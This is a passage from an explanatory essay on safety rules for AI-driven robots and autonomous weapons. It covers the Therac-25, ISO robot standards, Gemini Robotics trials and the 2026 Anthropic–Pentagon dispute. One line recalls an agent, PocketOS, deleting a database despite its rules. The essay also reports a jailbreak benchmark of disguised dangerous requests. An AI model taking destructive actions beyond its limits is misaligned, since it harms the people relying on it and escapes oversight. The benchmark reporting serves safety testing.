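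The Therac-25's own record was misleading too, because the machine's operating conditions changed as its operators gained practice. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on it before the first accident there. Only a fast operator could trigger the error, and the operators had become faster.

AECL had also done a safety analysis in 1983 that left out programming errors. AECL still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. After the accidents, AECL added hardware protection, including an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

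Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a later retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. This is also true of modern robots. An interlock can contain software, but it has to work separately from the program it is meant to stop, and engineers have to show that it rarely fails.

### How factories protect people from robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in February 2025 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the workplace around it, including fences, sensors and tools. Tools are included because a saw makes the same arm much more dangerous than a sponge does.

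The usual protections work whatever program moves the robot:

| Protection | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | The robot stops until someone deliberately resets it |
| Protective stop | A door switch, scanner or other safety device | The robot stops automatically and can resume once conditions are safe |
| Guarded door | Someone opens a door in the fence | A protective stop, and closing the door doesn't restart the robot |
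| Reduced speed | A technician switches to manual mode | The robot moves at no more than 25 centimetres a second |
| Enabling switch | The technician lets go, or squeezes too hard | The robot stops |
| Speed and separation monitoring | A person comes too close | The robot slows down or stops |
| Power and force limiting | The robot touches someone | The force stays below a limit for that part of the body |

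The enabling switch protects technicians who have to stand inside the fence to program the robot. It has three positions, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle one. A frightened technician may let go of the switch or clench it, and either reaction stops the robot.

The last two protections in the table let people and robots share a space without a fence. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, ISO moved them into ISO 10218 from a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, along with hand guiding, in which a worker steers the arm directly. When a robot presses on someone, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force to 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. It also limits pressure, since a small force on a sharp edge can still cut.

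None of these measures depends on the robot doing its task well. A factory could connect an untested AI model to an arm inside a properly guarded fence, and its mistakes would probably break parts and damage equipment rather than injure a worker. A fence also makes a good first stage because the company can collect evidence of how the robot performs in real work before anyone stands next to it.

### Performance levels

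The protections can fail. A scanner may stop detecting people, or a relay may stick and leave the motors running. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, therefore assigns each safety function a performance level, from "a" to "e", based partly on how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work if someone needed it.

| Performance level | Average operating time between dangerous failures |
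|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 333,000 hours |
| c | About 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

If 1,000 robots each ran for 6,000 hours a year, their stop functions would have between 18 and 60 dangerous failures a year in total at level b, and between 0.6 and 6 at level d, which is common for industrial robots. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before someone finds the fault.

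According to IBF Solutions, level b is usually enough under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 for a new class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Other industrial robots must meet higher requirements. The standard thus requires more reliability where a failure would do more harm.

A factory can't confirm level d by watching a robot, because one robot would take 114 years to run for a million hours. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from data on how often each component fails. They also duplicate important parts and have the system test itself, so that one fault doesn't disable the protection. This works for simple devices whose failures engineers understand, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how often a large neural network will misjudge a situation.

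*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tests AI models on recognising physical dangers and expresses the hope that better models will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Current models are far from doing so. A model that faced one dangerous situation an hour and handled 99.5% of them correctly would fail every 200 hours on average. The least reliable safety function allowed at the standard's performance level d fails once in a million hours, which is 5,000 times less often.

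### How much distance a robot needs

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers have to calculate how close a person may come before the robot starts to stop. The formula adds up all the distance that could disappear before the robot is still:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
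| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach past the sensor's boundary before it detects them | These three add up to 0.20 m |
| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's position | |
| S | Minimum separation | 1.09 m |

In the example, a robot moving at 1 metre a second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. Engineers commonly assume a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows down steadily, another 0.15 metres before it stops. Adding the 0.20 metres of margin gives a total of 1.09 metres.

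The person's movement accounts for more than half of the minimum separation, so a slower response increases it considerably. If an AI model had to recognise the person before the robot could brake, and this took one second instead of 0.1, the person could walk 2.08 metres and the robot would travel 1.00 metre before braking. The minimum separation would rise to 3.43 metres. This is a good reason to use a fast, dedicated sensor to detect the person.

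The required distance also grows with speed. If the same robot moved at 2 metres a second and braked equally hard, it would need 2.12 metres, nearly twice as much.

Robots also lose working time when they stop for people. If workers come within 1.09 metres of a robot 30 times an hour, and each interruption lasts 20 seconds, the robot is idle for ten minutes of every hour. Managers may then be tempted to shrink the protected area or switch the sensor off. A company that wants to keep its interlocks on has to lay out the workplace so that people rarely trigger them.

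### Robots that fall over when they stop

The calculation assumes that a stopped robot is safe. This is true of most factory arms, which are bolted to the floor and have brakes that hold the joints when the power goes off. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright, so it can fall on someone nearby if an emergency stop cuts the power. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could easily hit a person standing 1.09 metres away as it falls.

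IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. They don't account for how unstable a humanoid is when it walks.

A humanoid could stop walking but keep its motors on to stay balanced. The balancing software would then be part of the safety function and have to be as reliable as the rest of it. Cutting power would no longer be a safe response to every fault, so a fault in the balancing software could be dangerous whether the motors stay on or not.

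The robot could also crouch or sit before the power goes off. If this takes two seconds, a person can walk another 3.2 metres, so the robot has to start much earlier. A fence large enough to contain a falling robot avoids the problem, but it removes much of the reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in places designed for people.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs, on wheels or by other means. In its proposal, ISO explained that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots. The standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. Companies were already using self-balancing robots when ISO made the proposal.

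The new standard was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, and it still needs further drafts and votes before publication. Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication around mid-2028, by which time companies may have been running humanoids near people for several years.

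Even then, the standard will apply only to industrial workplaces. ISO 10218 likewise excludes healthcare robots, household robots and robots that serve the public. A company that tests a humanoid in a factory under these standards will have good evidence for using it in another factory, but not for using it to care for an elderly person at home.

### Doing the wrong task gently

A general-purpose robot can also cause harm while staying within every limit on speed, distance and force. Google's technical report on an earlier robot model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes a safety test built from real hospital injury reports. One of these injury reports concerns a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot that handed him the pill would move slowly and touch him lightly, if at all, so no force sensor would detect anything wrong.

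The factory approach avoids this problem because an ordinary industrial robot has one job. Engineers know it will weld car doors, so they can list the dangers in advance. They can't do the same for a household robot because they can't list every object it might pick up and every person it might hand one to.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests a language model that directs a humanoid working beside a person. The model gets safety rules based on ISO 10218, such as limiting speed to 30% when someone is less than a metre away. These rules use measurements, so ordinary software can check whether the robot follows them. The rule "do not hand the tool blade-first" is harder to check, because the software would have to recognise the tool, find the blade and detect that the robot is handing it over.

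The rules are instructions that the language model receives once, at the start, and has to keep applying, like the rules the PocketOS agent had before it deleted the database. A company could enforce the speed limit separately in the motor controller, but it has to rely on the model's judgement for the blade.

A physical limit can sometimes replace a robot's judgement. A lock on the medicine cabinet keeps the robot away from the pills whatever it decides, and a kitchen robot doesn't need access to the garage. This is the physical equivalent of removing a password from an agent's files. It works for a few obviously dangerous objects, but a kitchen robot needs to handle knives, kettles and bleach for much of its work.

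### A 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz

Two results from November 2026 show how competent AI-controlled robots have become. The first comes from *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), a November 10 post in which Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, the model helped an Apollo 2 humanoid complete its task 96% of the time.

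According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job, so the 96% is a result for the two models together.

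This is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. The figure could count individual brackets, in which case the robot would get all ten right in a ten-bracket container only about 66% of the time, or it could count whole containers, which would make the robot much more reliable.

How serious the other 4% is also depends on what went wrong. A robot that drops a bracket and tries again loses a few seconds, but one that puts the wrong bracket in the container could stop the line or, if nobody notices, send a badly assembled car further down it. The published figure combines these failures.

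The model does much worse on some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports results from Google's own tests:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Progress is clearly fast, since the earlier model couldn't do two of these tasks at all. But a factory that let the robot sweep the floor because it had sorted brackets with 96% success would find that it failed almost half the time. Permissions for robots therefore need to specify the task, just as California's permits specify the roads.

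### 61 successes in 100 simulated episodes

The other result concerns general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot.

Each model attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, it practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each from a fresh copy of those files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

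Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Like every other model, it also walked to its goal without disturbing a package in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

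Loading was particularly hard. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis also publishes a partial-credit score, on which Astra gets 71.0. The 61 is more useful for deciding what a robot may do, because a plate left halfway into a dishwasher can still break.

The Mercedes trial measured one narrow task on real machinery, with models that Google had developed for robots. Artificial Analysis measured ten different tasks in a simulation, where mistakes cause no damage. Ten episodes per task also give only a rough estimate of each success rate. These numbers therefore don't establish that Google's model is 50% better than OpenAI's.

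Neither figure measures safety. In the simulation, a dish counts as loaded once it rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it, even if the robot swung its elbow through a space where a person might stand. When the robot makes pour-over coffee, it can spill up to 5% of the water and still succeed, although hot water could burn someone's hand.

Conversely, a robot that freezes whenever it is unsure may have a poor success rate but never hurt anyone. A company deciding whether to let a robot work near people should therefore record, at least, how often the robot completes the task and, separately, how often it does something that could injure someone, including cases where an interlock stopped it in time.

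### The safeguards around Google's models

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares Google's protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. It divides them into physical safety, operational safety and semantic safety, which concerns whether an action makes sense. A hazard that gets through one slice will probably be stopped by another, provided the holes don't line up. They might line up if the same model chose the action and judged whether it was safe.

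Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model halts a humanoid while a person is near and resumes once the area is clear. This behaviour resembles speed and separation monitoring, but no performance level applies to it, and Google said of the equivalent feature in an earlier version that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

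The model's timing is another reason for caution. Google reports an average error of 0.96 seconds when ER 2 identifies the moment something happens, such as when a cup becomes full. That test doesn't measure how quickly the model notices people, but a person can walk about 1.5 metres in 0.96 seconds, which is more than the separation distance in the earlier example.

Google therefore also recommends separate controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and limiting force, plus safety mechanisms designed for the particular robot. These mechanisms can include the protections that ISO 10218 requires. The recommendations come from *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. Google tested that model mainly on stationary two-armed robots and treats the risks of moving around as out of scope.

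Google also bars customers from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). This includes healthcare, transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The restriction makes more sense as a warning not to rely on the model alone to prevent injuries, since a literal reading would rule out much factory work, where a humanoid can injure someone with a metal bracket.

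Google has built its own benchmarks to test the model's judgement. ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

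EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the 99.5% alongside the 96% from Mercedes-Benz, but the two results are for different models. 凤凰网 points out that the 99.5% belongs to Argon, not to Gemini Robotics 2.5. A factory that wanted both results would need Argon, or a model equally hard to trick, to decide which requests reach the model that moves the arms.

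These tests address the danger of a robot doing the wrong task gently, which interlocks would not prevent. A company could combine the tests with the factory protections to widen a robot's access in steps. It might first allow one task inside a fence, then remove the fence but keep the robot away from people, and later allow contact at limited force. At each step, it could require that the interlocks had rarely activated, and test the robot on requests it should refuse. The interlocks would stay on throughout, even if they had not stopped the robot for a year.

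## Autonomous weapons and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A factory can protect workers by limiting a robot's speed and force, but a weapon has to be destructive to be useful, so its safety depends mostly on whether it hits the right target. The main US rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

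In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in deploying such weapons, and Anthropic said it might one day support them, but they disagreed about who decides when AI is reliable enough for that use.

### Three categories of weapon

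The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides, however simple or advanced the software is:

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do once the weapon is active |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | Sometimes nothing, as with a homing missile after launch |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
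| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

Autonomous weapons are not new. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. But a commander might send a swarm of drones after a formation that scatters during the 20 minutes they take to arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it's unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a person selected. Just Security says the Pentagon should settle such cases.

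Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on what its users allow it to do. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can find targets and carry out a whole mission. In 2023 its chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack. A military could make such a drone autonomous by changing its operating rules, perhaps with little new engineering.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

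Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each target. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

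Some flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while officers planning a raid may have days. But that flexibility creates the same difficulty for outsiders as California's undefined "unreasonable risk".

A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

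### Testing and two senior reviews

The directive requires tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it counts a failure caused by jamming, decoys or a cyberattack as a failure of the weapon. This is a harder standard than a driverless car faces, since people on the road don't usually try to deceive the car. A good test record can also quickly become unreliable. For example, an enemy who learns that a weapon recognises tanks by their heat can heat up civilian trucks so that the weapon mistakes them for tanks.

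A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The directive doesn't require an interlock (a separate mechanism, such as a timer that disarms the warhead) to enforce this.

Most autonomous weapons need two promotions from senior officials, on top of the usual approvals:

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
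|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding (operational use) | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Test results, operators' training and controls, whether engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and a full legal review |

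The directive assigns one under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no figures for them. Officials judge whether the evidence is good enough, as they do under California's rules for driverless cars.

A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Any change made after the first operational tests also requires appropriate testing to check that critical safety features still work. California, by contrast, doesn't require new test miles for a software update alone.

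Breaking Defense (2023) describes the revision as turning a vague review into a clear procedure, with a flowchart, without adding major new limits. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. A clear procedure makes it easier to get a weapon approved, but it also gives officials specific grounds for refusing one.

### Exemptions, the waiver and the missing record

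Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, although the testing rules still apply:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other platforms with people aboard against sudden or overwhelming attacks, by firing at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

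The directive as a whole excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders also don't know how often the reviews happen. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" one, as Human Rights Watch (2023) reports. The reason may be that no weapon had needed a review, as some have concluded, or that the Pentagon had not disclosed one. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

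### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Defensive weapons are exempt partly because people may die if nobody fires in time. But the exemption depends on the weapon correctly recognising what is coming towards it. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot anti-missile and anti-aircraft battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

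The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had shown it flying straight at the battery. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

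The inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for recognising this type of missile were very broad. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them too little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

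A person made the final decision, but nearly all of that person's information came from the computer that had made the mistake. Like Utah's doctors, the crew needed independent evidence to catch the machine's errors. A headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were could have provided it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also found that crews needed to be more involved and have more control, and that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly.

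By the board's figures, the Patriot could look either very safe or very dangerous, depending on the measure. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriots shot down two friendly planes, or roughly one per 20,000 missions. But Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, apparently successfully each time, so friendly planes made up two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. The Patriot might have been approved under a threshold based on the first rate, but it would have stayed under much closer supervision under one based on the second.

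### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

Unlike the Patriot's software, which followed fixed rules for a narrow job, Claude is a general-purpose language model. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

In January 2026, a Pentagon memorandum required officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts within 180 days. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes the memorandum: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

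Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, which it opposed on civil liberties grounds, and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

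Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He argued that Anthropic's limits could endanger critical operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the military would get used to a company's model and then be unable to use it in an emergency.

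If neither side wanted these weapons yet, Anthropic's exception would have had little effect on the Pentagon in the short term. But the Pentagon can amend or waive its own directive, and it wanted to keep that choice. Anthropic wanted a contractual limit that would still bind the Pentagon if its policy changed.

The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let it force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential.

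On February 27, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to apply the supply-chain designation and to bar its contractors, suppliers and partners from working with Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two federal courts in March. On March 26, a district judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Under the two rulings, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted legally.

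The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That was about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue Anthropic reported in February, and annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, according to Legis1. The ban on working with defence contractors was potentially much more damaging, because many large technology companies also sell to the military.

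### Who should judge reliability

The first argument for letting a supplier refuse is that it knows its model's weaknesses. Anthropic trained Claude, tests it constantly and sees how it fails. A model that is good at summarising intelligence reports may be bad at telling a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool. Under the Pentagon's principles, which are included in the directive, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within them. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing, which makes its warning more credible. Other suppliers restrict dangerous uses too, as Google does with its robotics models.

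But Anthropic didn't publish a failure rate for Claude in weapons or say what rate it would accept. Without a threshold, the company could keep refusing however much the technology improved.

The military's case is partly about information too. The military knows where it would use a weapon, what the enemy is likely to do and what would happen without the weapon, and much of this is secret. An autonomous defence that fails one time in 50 may be worth using if the alternative is to let every missile through. Military commanders also answer to elected leaders, unlike the head of a private company. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect itself from decisions by chief executives.

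This argument would be more convincing if outsiders could see that the Pentagon's reviews were rigorous. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also doesn't settle whether a weapon works well enough, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians but doesn't set a maximum error rate for software.

In practice, neither side can judge reliability alone. Consider a weapon that recognises every enemy vehicle but mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones:

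| Place | Enemy vehicles or vessels | Civilian vehicles or vessels | Civilian ones attacked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city | 10 | 990 | About 10 |
| Open sea, with the same 1% error rate | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

About half of the weapon's targets would be civilian in the city, compared with about one in 100 at sea. The supplier may know the error rate and the military may know how many civilians are nearby, but a sound decision requires both facts. The error rate could also differ between the two places.

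Joint testing, as Anthropic proposed, would have helped with this. The supplier could share what it knows about the model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon's testing office could run trials under secret conditions and report the results to Congress. The supplier and the Pentagon would still have to agree on who makes the decision when they interpret the results differently. The military would probably have to make that decision for a weapon it operates, but a company could decline to supply a model it believed would fail.

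### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to prepare standard testing methods. It also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

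The deadline was September 3. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. If the Pentagon has made changes without publishing them, the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

The memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to other national security agencies. Those agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Checking each change keeps earlier tests relevant but can delay safety fixes, as with software updates to driverless cars.

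Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the text is less clear. Switching off a system during a battle would plainly violate the policy, but a company that excluded one use before signing a contract might argue that nobody had depended on the model for that use.

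Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that a rushed update would endanger American troops. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict or close American bases. Ordinary tests can't measure the probability of such an incident, because the enemy would choose when to cause it.

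### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers weapon systems, but AI may influence who dies without controlling a weapon. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped plan 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026. In the early days of the war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That account doesn't establish that Claude selected the school.

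A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers were reviewing attacks at all times, each would have 72 minutes per attack, which might be enough to check recent satellite images. Five officers would have about seven minutes each. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control when AI shortens the time available (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval can also become habitual, as it did for many Claude Code users.

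CSIS proposes extending the directive to any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. This would close an important gap, because a military could otherwise connect a dozen semi-autonomous drones to a program that picks their targets, and each drone taken alone might appear to need no senior review. But the proposal wouldn't cover software that only recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon would need rules for such software on how much time and independent information the person gets.

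### Whether any reliability is enough

Anthropic's objection could disappear if the technology improved. Other critics think a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* argues that a machine can't understand the value of a human life, and that autonomous weapons violate people's dignity by treating them as data.

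Critics also worry that nobody will be accountable. If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can try them. If an autonomous weapon shoots a civilian, the commander may not have intended it and the programmer may not have foreseen it. The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for using AI lawfully. This gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it may be unfair to punish someone for a mistake they couldn't have predicted.

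The US government replies that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths. Defenders of these weapons can also point out that artillery already kills people whom nobody has individually identified. But a person chooses where and when to fire artillery. An autonomous weapon that searches a city for a week leaves far more of the decision to software than one that searches empty sea for ten minutes.

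The disagreement is sharpest if the weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. If it killed five civilians in a battle where soldiers would have killed ten, a ban would lead to five more deaths. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths or argue that the comparison wouldn't hold in a real war, where enemies adapt and commanders might attack more often because their own troops are safer. Gallego makes a version of the last argument, telling NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to go to war.

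The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a narrower position. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Missile defences could therefore continue under these strict conditions, but weapons that target people would be banned however well they performed in tests.

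About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US does not support one.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could make part of the decision itself instead of leaving it all to the Pentagon and its suppliers. An open letter quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) argued that Americans shouldn't have to rely on a private company as the last defence of their constitutional rights.

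MeriTalk describes three bills that senators introduced in 2026:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, and ban the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches.
- Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a named commander to keep final authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons.
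- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear deployment and domestic surveillance.

The effect of Schiff's bill would depend on what "final authority" means. If a commander had to approve every shot, the rule could prevent the use of automatic missile defence. If the commander only had to approve switching the system on, the bill might add little to the current directive.

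A Senate committee has also approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Congress could use these reports to see how often weapons fail and whether the reviews catch the problems. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but it doesn't define them.

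### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

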